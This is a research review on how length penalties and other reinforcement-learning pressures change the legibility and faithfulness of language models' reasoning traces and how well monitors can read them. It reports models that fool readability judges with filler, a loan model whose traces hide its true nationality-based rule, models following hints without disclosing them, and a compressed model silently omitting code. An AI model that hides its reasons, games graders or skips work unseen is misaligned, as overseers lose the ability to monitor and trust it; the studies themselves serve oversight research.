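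The token counts are evidence against a stronger version of the explanation, in which training has refined the language of traces into a code more efficient than English. They don't rule out a length penalty that pushes the model towards a rough human shorthand. If there is such a penalty, abbreviations that use more tokens than the words they replace should start to disappear over a long enough training run.

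Shorthand that comes from human writing can still be hard for people to read. Several replies pointed out that notes written for oneself can be nearly useless to anyone else, even when every word is English. The puzzle traces are easy to decode because the reader knows the animals and the rules. A trace from a week-long programming task could use the same kind of shorthand for files, tests and plans the reader has never seen.

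The writer is optimistic partly because good essays pack far more into each sentence than a typical trace does and are still readable, so traces could become much denser without leaving ordinary English. But essayists revise for readers, while a reward for short, correct answers is the same whether the sentences are elegant or cryptic. As one reply observed, people nearly always use language to communicate with someone else. A trace that nobody grades for clarity isn't under the same pressure to be understandable.

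The writer and critics also disagreed somewhat about what would count as a new language. The writer notes that when people need better tools for thinking, they usually add a notation to a language they already have, as mathematicians did for calculus. Critics answered that jargon and shorthand gradually become something outsiders can't follow, and that human languages also change gradually rather than suddenly splitting off. The writer accepts that semantic drift is a separate possibility and that the token counts don't measure it.

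### Dense grammar in finished prose

Models may also be developing a compressed style in the text they write for users. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) examines chat replies, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, but not reasoning traces, so it can't show whether traces have changed in the same way.

They looked for features that psychologists have linked to slower or more difficult reading. Some save words, such as leaving out "that" in "the house the contractors built", turning a noun into a verb ("calendar it") or stacking three or more nouns together. Others are long distances between grammatically related words, pairs of words that never occur in a reference collection, and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail."

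The human comparison texts were film subtitles for chat, posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange for coding, and 2,934 highly rated student essays. All nine of the more advanced models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.6, GLM and Kimi, used more rare word combinations than the human writers did, and more often gave inanimate subjects verbs that normally describe living things. In conversation, most also put more distance between grammatically linked words and used more stacked nouns and more clauses without "that".

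Film dialogue differs a lot from technical conversation, so Clark and colleagues added a second comparison. They machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps roughly the same meaning. Most of the difficult features became less common, but clauses that included "that" became more common. This suggests that the models could have written the same thing more plainly.

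Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common phrases in any text, so part of the change may come from the translator. But text from the small Llama models and the basic version of Olmo, another open model, changed much less. Within the Olmo family, the effect on rare word combinations was larger in the model trained to follow instructions than in the basic model, and larger still in the reasoning model. This suggests that something in later training contributes, but it isn't specific evidence for a length penalty.

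The trend isn't uniform. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. The effects were also smaller in essays than in chat and coding.

### A small test of a length penalty on grammar

Clark and colleagues tested the cause directly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Nearly every event had two correct phrasings, one shorter than the other by a known number of tokens. They varied the length penalty and trained the model with and without a second penalty for moving away from the original model.

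With neither a length penalty nor a penalty for moving away from the original model, the share of short phrasings ranged from 0% to 100% across the three runs, depending on the random starting conditions. Any length penalty pushed every run towards the short form. For the two trained constructions with an optional "that", the models left the word out more than 98% of the time, whereas people include or omit it depending on the context. The penalty for moving away from the original model made the shift more gradual but didn't prevent it.

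The models' grammar drifted even in the runs without a length penalty, where nothing rewarded shorter sentences. When there was a penalty, it determined the direction of the drift. The same could happen in maths training like DeepSeek's, where a length penalty may be applied with little or nothing to keep the model writing in its earlier style.

The models also dropped "that" in some constructions outside the training data, after "sure" and "so". They showed a preference for the short form in only one of four less closely related choices of wording, the choice between two ways of expressing possession, and only when trained without the penalty for moving away from the original model.

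All the shorter sentences were ordinary English, so the experiment did not produce a private dialect. The task also required each sentence to describe the whole event, so the model could save tokens only by changing the wording. In a reasoning trace, a model under the same penalty could leave out a step instead.

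## Training experiments that test what makes traces unreadable

Clark and colleagues varied only the length penalty in training, but their model just had to describe an event in a sentence. Other researchers have tried similar experiments on models that reason through maths problems. The most direct is *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, published in January 2026 by a team from the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research. The team hoped to produce a model whose compressed reasoning was unreadable but still worked, so that researchers could study it. Token budgets didn't produce one, though other training pressures did produce gibberish.

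### How the SPAR team trained its models

The team started with two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They trained these models further with DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, typically on 128 questions per step with five rollouts per question. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and Big-Math, a larger collection that also includes olympiad problems. To save computing power, the team left the original weights fixed and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights.

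The researchers varied the token budget, how randomly the model chose its tokens, and whether training encouraged or discouraged moving away from the original model. Another language model, Grok 4 Fast, rated the readability of traces from 0 to 100, based on grammar, word choice, ease of understanding and whether the text was "neither too terse nor too verbose". The last criterion makes the score a poor measure of how a length penalty affects readability, because a short trace could lose points even if every sentence was clear. The researchers based their conclusions about token budgets mainly on accuracy, length and sample traces.

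### What token budgets did

The token-budget experiments used the 7-billion-parameter model on Big-Math, with Aggarwal and Welleck's two-sided reward. The team usually set α at 0.002, nearly seven times the value in the original paper, so each token over or under the target reduced the reward more.

In the first experiment, some problems had a budget of 10 tokens and others 500. After 8,000 examples, the model used about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems and got 86.5% of them right, compared with 88.8% of the 500-token problems. It had learned to be more concise with little loss of accuracy, but was still far over the 10-token budget. The reward gave it some incentive not to go shorter. At 270 tokens and 86.5% accuracy, the average reward is about 0.35, so a 10-token guess would have to be right more than 35% of the time to earn more.

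On the 500-token problems, the model sometimes padded its response with plain English text. For one question, it correctly multiplied three test plans by five, then added a "Problem 2" made from the prompt's instructions about the budget and wrote that this problem was incomplete.

The second experiment set a budget of 50 tokens for every problem and ran for about 30,000 examples. By the end, the model had mostly stopped doing useful computation and was adjusting its wording to reach exactly 50 tokens. In one problem, A runs 200 metres in 18 seconds and beats B by 7 seconds, and the model had to find the winning distance. It wrote that the speeds and the time difference were known, then stated three times that the result was 14 metres, when the correct answer is 56.

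The model could have solved this problem within 50 tokens using ordinary human shorthand. A line such as "B 25s, 8m/s, 7×8=56" (an invented example) contains all the working and should fit easily. Instead, the model used the tokens on full sentences and repetition, adopting neither human shorthand nor a new style of its own.

On long runs like this, even the training reward sometimes fell. The team attributes this to the formula, which penalises even tiny deviations from the budget. The algorithm probably made this worse, because dividing by the group's spread can make those deviations produce full-sized updates. Training can then keep improving the match to the budget while accuracy declines.

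The team therefore added a margin around the target, and long runs went somewhat better. They also tried increasing the penalty gradually, which slowed learning but made little difference to the final result.

In another run, the budgets fell from 300–500 tokens to 0–200 over 30,000 problems, with a margin of 50. By the end, the model's traces averaged about 180 tokens, and their length depended little on the exact budget. Accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%. The reasoning was generally legible, though not always coherent.

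For one question about where a function crosses zero, the trace listed only three planned steps in plain English, and the model did the calculation in its answer. The budget covered the whole response, so moving the calculation there saved no tokens, but a monitor reading only the trace would have missed it.

The SPAR team found no good examples of text both illegible and functional, and takes "some reassurance" from this about the use of token budgets in leading models. The declining-budget run best supports that view, because a dialect would be most useful just before accuracy collapses, and this run took the model through that stage gradually. The model lost accuracy, but its language stayed readable.

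### Other length penalties, and one that clipped the language

A model with about a billion parameters also lost accuracy under a length penalty in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026). A penalty of 0.005 per token cut its average response on GSM8K from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 within 50 training steps, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By those figures, the average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because shorter responses reduced the penalty by more than the drop in accuracy lowered the reward.

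*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that early in training, shorter responses were more often correct, so the length penalty and the outcome reward favoured the same rollouts. This link weakened as training continued. The paper concludes that constant pressure to shorten responses can gradually move a model from cutting redundant reasoning to reasoning too little.

The language did change in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026). Training had a compression phase followed by a phase that restored accuracy. During compression, the model adopted a "telegraphic" style, with phrases such as "cosine even, sine odd" and formulas mixed into sentence fragments. This style mostly disappeared during the accuracy phase. The word "but" also became rarer as the traces shrank and more common as they grew again.

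This is better evidence than the SPAR results that length pressure can change how a reasoning model writes. The style, which included dropped verbs, appeared under the pressure and mostly went away afterwards. The two phases could have differed in other ways that affected the style, but the reversal makes the length-penalty explanation hard to dismiss entirely.

Anyone who knows some trigonometry can still expand "cosine even, sine odd" into a full sentence. As with DeepSeek's V3.2, the model seems to have used a kind of shorthand that people already write. When the training in this paper collapsed, the output was readable, but the model gave wrong answers immediately, without any reasoning, because a short wrong answer could get a higher reward than a long correct one.

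Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, adapted the same paper's length penalty for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI about 17 times the size of the larger SPAR model. The penalty applies only when all eight responses to a question are correct. Responses up to the median length lose nothing. Above the median, the penalty rises linearly to 1 for the longest response. If the median is 800 tokens and the longest response has 1,600, a response of 1,200 tokens loses 0.5.

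They trained an adapter for 200 steps on GPQA science questions. GPT-5.6-Luna then scored each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The combined score is the geometric mean of the two. MMLU-Pro, the last test in the table, covers 14 academic subjects.

| Test | Median tokens | Accuracy | Coverage | Combined score |
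|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 881 → 261 | 50.4% → 44.3% | 3.67 → 3.24 | 3.79 → 3.48 |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 2,646 → 1,255 | 77.9% → 58.8% | 3.78 → 3.41 | 3.87 → 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 258 → 89 | 78.6% → 75.5% | 3.93 → 3.79 | 3.96 → 3.87 |

These averages limit how far legibility can have fallen. Average legibility must be at least the average combined score squared, divided by average coverage. For GPQA-Diamond after compression, that is 3.48² / 3.235, or about 3.74. The maximum is 4, so legibility fell by at most 0.26, while coverage fell by about 0.43. The traces became 70% shorter mainly by leaving out reasoning, and the judge could still read what remained.

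A language model may find clipped notes easier to follow than a person would, so the legibility scores could be too high. But they should have fallen much further if the traces were written in a wholly private dialect.

### Random sampling and rewards for divergence

The SPAR team had more success producing gibberish when they made sampling more random. A language model assigns a probability to every potential next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. At a temperature of 1, the model samples according to those probabilities, while at 1.5 it picks unlikely tokens much more often. The team also tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for less predictable text.

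The 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote more and more nonsense over several GSM8K runs with a temperature of 1.5 and a small entropy bonus, while its accuracy stayed stable or improved. One problem is to find how many weeks Carrie must work to buy an $800 phone if she gets $240 for her old one and earns $80 a week. Scraps of code and words in Thai, Korean and Arabic interrupt the trace, but the subtraction, the division and the answer of seven weeks are still in readable English.

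The model seemed to have learned to ignore the nonsense. Sometimes a strange token replaced a name or a word like "next", but the calculations remained legible. The nonsense also appeared in the final answers. With a lower temperature, or without the entropy bonus, the GSM8K runs produced little or no nonsense.

The same odd tokens, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and two Chinese phrases, often recurred in runs that started from different random seeds. Training may tend to settle on the same few tokens rather than produce different gibberish in each run, so a strange word that recurs often in the traces of a model such as o3 does not necessarily have a meaning.

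The team also trained the same small model on about 64,000 Big-Math problems at a temperature of 1.5, this time with no entropy bonus. The trained model still put some nonsense into its traces when they lowered the sampling temperature to 1. In a problem about walnut trees, it wrote "FFFFFF need to find the total number" but added four and six correctly. The team doesn't know why this run produced nonsense without an entropy bonus when the GSM8K runs seemed to need one.

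In a third set of experiments, the team rewarded the model for diverging from the original model instead of penalizing it as usual. The model often solved the problem in plain English and then added a long string of repeated symbols. In one example, it correctly added up eight hours of activities, restated the result several times and then filled hundreds of tokens with punctuation. Adding junk at the end of a response is an easy way to diverge because it doesn't interfere with the solution.

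When the researchers asked such a model what its repeated text meant, it mostly explained the maths problem again. This is consistent with the text meaning nothing, though models can't reliably explain their own behaviour. At a temperature of 0.3, some models rewarded for divergence still stayed fully legible after two passes through GSM8K, probably because they rarely sampled anything strange enough for training to reinforce.

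All this gibberish either made the responses longer or replaced unneeded words, so the results fit unstable training and leftover text much better than compression as explanations.

### A length window that forced longer traces

One informal report connects a length reward to gibberish. In a comment on *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a researcher described training Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking on questions from prediction markets. The traces kept getting shorter, apparently because the questions were too hard for longer reasoning to help. To stop this, the researcher penalised the model in proportion to how far each trace fell outside a range of 800 to 1,200 tokens.

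The traces then became strange. In one, the model estimated the probability that Nintendo would announce the Switch 2 before Sony released the PS5 Pro. The trace began normally, but later contained phrases such as "the base rate for upcoming more multi-analyses" and long sentences that made no clear point. The model still gave an answer of about 40%.

According to the researcher, a window of 600 tokens plus or minus 400 produced normal traces, while one centred on 1,600, roughly the model's original average, produced complete gibberish. Higher temperatures made the gibberish appear sooner. In the researcher's view, the model had to write more than it needed to and filled the extra space with harmless nonsense.

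This evidence is anecdotal, since the researcher had deleted the logs and was studying something else. The windows differed in width as well as centre, so length may not explain the whole difference. The project was also training the model to cite a numbered list of reasoning principles, which accounts for some of the trace's odd references. Still, the account fits the idea that a generous two-sided budget can make traces strange by rewarding padding, which is the opposite of the usual explanation.

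*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a loosely parallel experiment, which trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 imitation on maths with different response lengths. Longer responses during training consistently reduced monitorability in most subject areas, perhaps because the reasoning became diffuse or redundant. But the paper measured what a monitor could learn from the traces, so it doesn't show that their language became strange.

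### Why useless text survives training

Useless text can persist in a trace because training reinforces it along with the rest of the trace when the answer is correct. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an online essay, compares such text to a vestigial organ, which remains after losing its function. Once a model can find the answer without some part of its trace, rollouts with and without that part score equally well, so training doesn't remove it.

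The essay tests this on a model from *Do models say what they learn?*, by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to assess loan applications and rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. In its traces, it discussed income, expenses and employment as if those had determined the decision, and never gave nationality as a reason.

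Arditi then made the trained model give its recommendation immediately. It followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for an analysis. Arditi concludes that the model mostly no longer needed its trace, and attributes the lower accuracy to the unfamiliar format. The same loan model came up in the debate about Jose's truncation test.

That conclusion is too strong. Half the applicants were Canadian, so a model that ignored nationality would score 50%. So without its trace, the model kept about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. An unfamiliar format may explain some of the loss, but the experiment can't show how much.

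Arditi and colleagues had also run a test that suggested the opposite. They took 1,200 traces that didn't mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt and kept the trace. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model usually followed the trace rather than the new nationality. The original traces were slanted towards one decision or the other. When two otherwise identical applicants spent $1,090 more than they earned, the model treated this as a minor concern for the Canadian and a serious risk for the American.

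The two results are compatible if the model had learned to apply the rule both with and without a trace. It could often apply the rule directly, but it followed the slant of the trace when one was present. The trace would then be partly redundant but still influence the answer, so a test that deletes text can give a different impression from one that keeps the text and changes the prompt. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do part of a task without its trace and still write one, but it doesn't show that the trace had no effect.

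In the comments below the essay, one reader thought a length penalty would mostly remove vestigial text if training used only outcomes and the model was tested on familiar problems, though the model might also start to hide a little information in its wording. The essay's author agreed that a penalty might make nearly every token useful but advised against it for that reason. The author expected a length penalty in the loan task to remove the trace entirely, much like the SPAR model that stopped computing, except that the loan model could still have got many answers right.

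Others disagreed about whether brevity makes hidden codes more likely. Some argued that models should be free to ramble, because a model that has to choose its words carefully might also learn to choose them to avoid suspicion. Others argued that a longer trace has more room for a code, since each word needs to carry less hidden information. None of the experiments here settles this.

The essay also includes a guess about one of OpenAI's experiments, in which a coding model left out words like "the" and "is" but still wrote long, useless attempts at a solution. Some traces may have earned no reward because they overran the context window or a time limit. That could have taught the model to drop small words generally, but not to drop the useless attempts, which may never have been long enough to cause a failure by themselves. If so, the same training run could produce both clipped grammar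 and wasted text without an explicit length penalty.

### Rewards for legible and illegible text

Developers could try to prevent drift by rewarding readable traces, but they would need a judge that the model couldn't fool. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* shows how that can fail, although it used the opposite reward. The experiment rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for solving maths problems with reasoning that didn't look like maths or normal English, and Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how illegible each trace was.

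The first judge was easily misled by filler. In one run, the model wrote a long stretch of meaningless words, many of them variations on "endurance", and then solved the problem in ordinary English. The judge gave the whole trace a high score for illegibility, although the useful part was clear. In another run, the model wrote normal maths and then repeated the last line until it ran out of space, which also partly misled the judge.

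A stronger version of the judge first found the lines that looked most like normal maths and then rated only those. The trick that had fooled the weaker judge no longer worked, and the model's traces became strings of small words such as "We the utilize them have", almost identical from one problem to the next. The model was only slightly more accurate than one that answered without reasoning, and far less accurate than models with readable traces. This continued for about 4,000 steps and a billion tokens, ten times as long as the model had needed to fool the weaker judge.

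This makes the SPAR result on token budgets less reassuring, because it may reflect the limits of small models more than the safety of token budgets. If a small model can't learn a working but unreadable style even when rewarded directly for being unreadable, it is unlikely to find one through a length penalty, which rewards such a style only indirectly. One commenter guessed that a 1.5-billion-parameter model was between 10 and 1,000 times too small to develop useful illegible reasoning.

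Baroni and Baker (2025), in *ARENA 6.0 Capstone*, report similar trouble in a five-day student project that tried to train Qwen3-4B to solve GSM8K problems with traces that led other models to the wrong answer. The attempt failed, partly because the model kept finding unintended ways to earn the reward. They also mention that successes were rare and that they had little experience with reinforcement learning, so the failure is weak evidence of what a longer project could achieve.

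A judge may reward the wrong quality even when the model doesn't fool it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models progressively longer portions of a trace and checked whether they could reach the right answer. Scores from open reward models, which developers use to grade text during training, didn't track this measure. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that still scored at least 3.74 out of 4 for legibility after compression, came 11th out of 12 models on the same measure, although its traces were the least repetitive. Text that a judge finds clear may therefore still leave out steps that a weaker reader needs.

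Besides compressing traces, Anwar and colleagues tested a way to improve them without using a judge during training. The method samples several traces and answers for each prompt, then rewards a trace for making its own answer more probable than the other traces do. Traces in a code that only the model understands could also earn this reward, so the method penalises changes in how the model gets from a given trace to an answer.

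The method recovered 56% of the lost combined score on GPQA-Diamond when applied after 200 steps of compression, and it kept 80% of the token savings. The median trace grew from 261 tokens to 384. On AIME, the method recovered only 24%. Some of the improvement probably came from the extra length, though 384 tokens is still less than half the original length.

### How far these results extend to larger models

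The most obvious difference between these experiments and commercial development is the amount of training. Training on 30,000 problems with five rollouts each comes to about 150,000 rollouts, whereas Reflection reported more than 100 million for its Beam model. Semantic drift could take far longer to appear than the SPAR runs lasted. Anwar and colleagues trained a much larger model, but only for 200 steps with small batches.

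Longer training could also give useless text a function. In response to the SPAR results, one commenter predicted that a model would eventually start to use its gibberish in some contexts because the text was already there. If so, experiments that stop at different stages of the same process might find gibberish that does nothing, gibberish that plain words could replace, or gibberish that the model depends on. The SPAR team also thinks that longer runs at high temperature are the most promising way to produce illegible reasoning that works.

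Adapter training may also have limited the results. The SPAR models learned to write nonsense with adapters alone, so adapters allow large changes in vocabulary, but a private dialect is harder to learn. Nobody has compared adapters with full training on this point, so it is unclear how much adapters limited the results.

The models also had little use for private words in these experiments. Most of the tasks were short maths problems, each with its own people and quantities, and few phrases recur often enough in a trace of 200 or 300 tokens for a shorter name to save much. An agent that works on the same software project for days might refer to one file, test or bug hundreds of times, so a short name would save far more. One researcher blames the loops in o3 on training on example traces, which the experiments also left out.

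The SPAR team also did not report any runs that combined a token budget with high-temperature sampling. The budget runs encouraged shorter traces but may have produced too few unusual phrasings for training to select from. The high-temperature runs produced many unusual phrasings but did not reward the shorter ones. Training with both would better test whether a length penalty can turn strange text into a compact dialect.

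## Training experiments on whether length penalties make traces less faithful

Most of the traces in those experiments stayed readable as they got shorter. But a length penalty can still remove the one sentence that an observer needs to see why the model chose its answer. As an invented example, a prompt might mention that a professor favours answer C. In a long trace, the model might work out answer B, remark that the professor probably knows better, and switch to C. In a short trace, it might just state that C fits the evidence best. Both traces would be fully legible, but only the long one discloses why the model chose C.

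Arora and Zanette give an example of this kind of shortening. When they asked a 7-billion-parameter model for 1 + 1, it wrote more than a page about apples, number lines, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms. After training with their strongest length penalty, it wrote three plain sentences. The cuts removed nothing of value, but the penalty would have rewarded cutting an admission just as much.

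A length penalty could also make traces more faithful. A model that follows a hint without mentioning it has to justify the hinted answer some other way, which makes the trace longer. Researchers at Anthropic had already found that shorter traces tended to disclose hints more often. If a penalty mainly removes the invented justification, the remaining trace could be more faithful than the original.

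### How the hint test works

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C from another answer, they attribute the switch to the hint and check whether the trace discloses the hint. The faithfulness score is the share of these switches where it does. If the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and the traces disclose the hint in 60 of those cases, the score is 30%.

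The score is based only on questions where the model switched from another answer to the hinted one. A length penalty can therefore change the score by changing which questions the model switches on, even if the model is as open as before about using the hint on any given question.

Chance also affects the score. Models sample their answers with some randomness, so a few answers would have changed to C without the hint. The test counts these switches as unfaithful if the trace doesn't mention the hint, even though the hint didn't cause them. If 40 of the 200 switches happened by chance, a model whose traces mentioned the hint only when it changed the answer, and every time it did, would score 80%. Training that makes a model's answers more consistent could raise its score without making its traces more faithful.

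### Fewer mentions of the hint

Arora and Zanette took two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained them for 100 steps on 3,200 maths problems. They used the penalty described earlier and varied its strength α from 0 to 0.4. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the models changed as follows.

| Model | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 7B | Accuracy, 7B |
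|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5,310 | 84.7% | 4,044 | 93.3% |
| α = 0 (no penalty) | 3,469 | 85.3% | 3,340 | 92.7% |
| α = 0.1 | 2,692 | 81.9% | 2,824 | 92.1% |
| α = 0.4 | 1,716 | 73.0% | 1,719 | 83.3% |

The smaller model's responses became 35% shorter even without a penalty. Arora and Zanette suggest that this was because the models had only imitated R1's traces and had never been through reinforcement learning, or because the problems were too easy. The model trained without a penalty (α = 0) is therefore the right baseline for judging the penalty's effect.

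Arora and Zanette also gave their models a hint test. They counted a trace as faithful if it contained keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor". The penalised models mentioned the hint less often, and Arora and Zanette concluded that the penalty had reduced faithfulness.

Shortening alone would cause some fall in mentions, because a shorter trace has less room for any given remark. The same paper found that the average number of times a model backtracked in a MATH-500 answer fell from 19.14 to 6.39. A passing reference to the professor may disappear for the same reason as unnecessary backtracking.

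NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency* describes a later study that found a similar effect in somewhat larger models. Researchers trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to reason at different target lengths. The shorter traces mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, but the hints influenced the answers at nearly the same rate. The researchers also trained a control with the same rewards for correctness and format but no length penalty, to separate the effect of compression from that of reinforcement learning.

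### A follow-up that found the opposite

Two researchers challenged Arora and Zanette's conclusion after a two-week project in early 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B with the same reward, on 2,400 problems from the same collection. They also tested the R1 imitations that Arora and Zanette had trained. Their hint test used several kinds of hint on about 5,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

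Faithfulness rose as the length penalty got stronger, in both of the models the researchers trained and in the 7-billion-parameter R1 imitation. The rise was roughly proportional to how much each model had shortened its traces on MATH-500. Accuracy on a recent maths competition held up, although they tested only one attempt per problem.

Much of the disagreement comes from how traces were scored. The follow-up used a language model as a judge and counted a trace as faithful only if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. A trace might mention the professor's view, say that the model will reason independently, and still end with the professor's answer. A keyword search would count that trace as faithful, but the stricter judge would not.

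The two researchers first tried to reproduce the original result by counting mentions. Their figures fell within the 95% confidence interval of Arora and Zanette's for all but one version of the models. When they applied the stricter rule to the same models, faithfulness rose with the penalty for every kind of hint.

The same model can show both results. As an invented example, suppose the original model switches to the hinted answer 100 times, mentions the hint in 60 of those traces and admits relying on it in 20. After training with a length penalty, it might mention the hint in 45 and admit relying on it in 30. Mentions would have fallen by a quarter and admissions risen by half, while traces that mention the hint but dismiss it would have dropped from 40 to 15.

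The rate of mention also differed quite a lot depending on whether the hint came at the start, in the middle or at the end of the prompt, and the researchers had to try several positions before they could match Arora and Zanette's figures. Position affected the rate more than the choice between scoring with a keyword search and scoring with a language model. For their main results, the researchers put the hint in the middle, which is more common in other studies and changed the most answers. The two teams' headline figures differ in both scoring and placement, so it's hard to say exactly how much of the gap comes from each.

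The stricter rule is closer to what faithfulness means, because it requires the trace to state what determined the answer. An observer who can see the prompt already knows about the professor, so a bare mention adds little, and a mention followed by a promise of independent reasoning can even mislead. But an observer who sees only the trace would learn something from a bare mention and could then check the prompt, so the fall in mentions is a loss for that observer.

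The stricter rule also depends more on the judge. A short trace contains few considerations, so the judge is more likely to take any mention of the hint as the reason for the answer. The score could therefore rise even if the model has not become more open.

### How much of the rise comes from shorter traces

If short traces were already more faithful before training, a penalty could raise average faithfulness just by making the model write more short traces. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B by grouping the traces that followed a hint by length. They took the original model's faithfulness score in each group and calculated what its average would have been if its traces had been as short as the penalised model's.

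For example, suppose the original model is faithful in 40% of short traces and 20% of long ones, and 30% of its traces are short. Its average is 26%. If training raises the share of short traces to 80% and changes nothing else, the average should be 36%. If the penalised model actually scores 50%, the change in length accounts for 10 of the 24 points gained, and the other 14 points (58% of the gain) are unexplained.

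In the real experiment, about 59% of the rise remained unexplained for the model with the strongest penalty. The penalised models were also more faithful than the original model in traces of the same length, and those with stronger penalties scored higher.

The researchers point out that they have ruled out length as the full explanation but have not shown that it accounts for the other 41%. Matching traces by length also doesn't match the questions by difficulty. The original model probably wrote its short traces for easy questions, while the penalised model wrote short traces for hard ones too, and difficulty may affect how often models mention hints.

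They considered whether backtracking could explain the rise. Training with the penalty made "wait" rarer per token on maths problems, but among hint-test traces of similar length, those with more backtracking were more often faithful. They speculate that a model alternating between its own answer and the hinted one sometimes ends the loop by openly citing the hint. But backtracking doesn't explain the rise, since the models trained with and without a penalty backtracked at about the same rate when they followed a hint.

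After a model switched to the hinted answer, they also showed it the trace and asked it directly whether the hint had been a significant input. To control for a general tendency to answer yes, they used a second question that asked it to confirm that it had *not* relied on the hint. A model scored 1 if it admitted the hint's influence both times and 0.5 if it admitted it once.

When the trace had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original model to admit using it. This remained true when it read a trace written by the original model, so the difference didn't come only from what the traces contained. The models may not have been recalling what had influenced them, because any reader could infer it from a trace that mentions the hint. But the penalty seems to have changed how the model answered questions about using the hint, as well as how much it wrote.

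### Reinforcement learning can change monitorability without a length penalty

The 59% figure compares the penalised model with the model before any reinforcement learning, so some of the unexplained rise may come from maths training itself. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* shows that this is plausible. It trained Qwen3-4B and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 imitation with rewards only for correct answers and proper format.

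They gave a monitor traces from hint tests and similar tests, then multiplied the share of influenced answers that it flagged by the share of uninfluenced answers that it did not flag. Rates of 70% and 80%, for example, give a score of 0.56. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its second rate is 0.

Maths training raised this score by as much as 0.11 in the first 300 steps, averaged over the two models, and the score then fell by 0.04. Training on following precise instructions raised it by 0.17 early on. The early figures use the best point within the 300 steps, so they somewhat overstate the gains. Science training helped much less and left Qwen3-4B considerably harder to monitor on coding questions. Both hint-test studies trained their models on maths for about 100 steps, within the period when scores can rise quickly without any length penalty.

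The study's limits on response length had a smaller effect than the difficulty of the training problems. The R1 imitation averaged 0.36 when trained with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a cap of 8,192. It averaged 0.39 when trained on easy problems and 0.21 when trained on hard ones. A low cap acts as a mild length penalty, so the cap result agrees more with the follow-up than with Arora and Zanette. But most of the difference came from maths and coding questions, and the score on general questions hardly changed.

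*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al.) found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. The two findings can both hold, because Guan and colleagues varied how long finished models reasoned, while the length caps were applied during training. A model's traces can become more informative when it has room to reason at length, even if training it to ramble makes them less informative.

Higher scores also don't necessarily mean that the answers depend more on the traces. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, monitorability usually rose as the models' responses became less random. Less random answers would also switch less often by chance in a hint test, so part of the gain could be an artifact of the test. Scores rose as the models gave more attention weight to the prompt's tokens while writing, and fell as they gave more to the trace while writing their answers. The researchers warn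 of a "false sense of monitorability", in which a model's trace refers closely to the prompt but its answer isn't based on that trace.

They therefore changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed with it. Qwen3-4B models that did well on this test usually also had high monitorability scores. The two results matched less consistently for the smaller model, one of the two that Arora and Zanette used.

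### Shortcuts that the trace may not mention

Hint tests detect only influences that researchers have planted. The follow-up also tested for shortcuts that nobody had suggested to the model. Qwen3-4B received a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and had to count the spelling mistakes. The original model got this right 94% of the time by writing out each word and checking it. Training with α = 0.4 lowered its accuracy to 84%.

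In half of its failures, the penalised model decided at the start to check whole paragraphs at a time, and found no mistakes. A monitor could have caught this shortcut, because the model wrote that it was working by paragraph. The model went back to checking every word when the researchers told it to work step by step, so it still had the ability. The difference between the models is about 2.3 standard deviations, but it comes from a single text and about 100 attempts per model, so it is suggestive at best.

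The coding shortcut was harder to spot. The researchers asked models to move one function out of a larger block of code and return the whole program. Their most compressed model usually moved the function correctly, but on two tasks it often stopped copying the rest of the code at the place where the function had been, which left the program incomplete. A language model that read the traces couldn't tell which responses would leave code out.

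The missing code didn't need any changes. When the researchers rearranged the program so that a later part did need editing, the model included that part and its performance recovered fully. They conclude that the model still did the essential part of the task. That description is generous from the user's point of view, but the result suggests that the model was saving tokens on copying rather than losing track of the work.

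The penalty counted tokens in both the trace and the answer, so omitting a token of code reduced it as much as omitting a token of reasoning. The model may have decided to omit code only while writing the answer, in which case the trace had no decision to disclose. A monitor that reads only traces would miss such an omission even if the traces were faithful.

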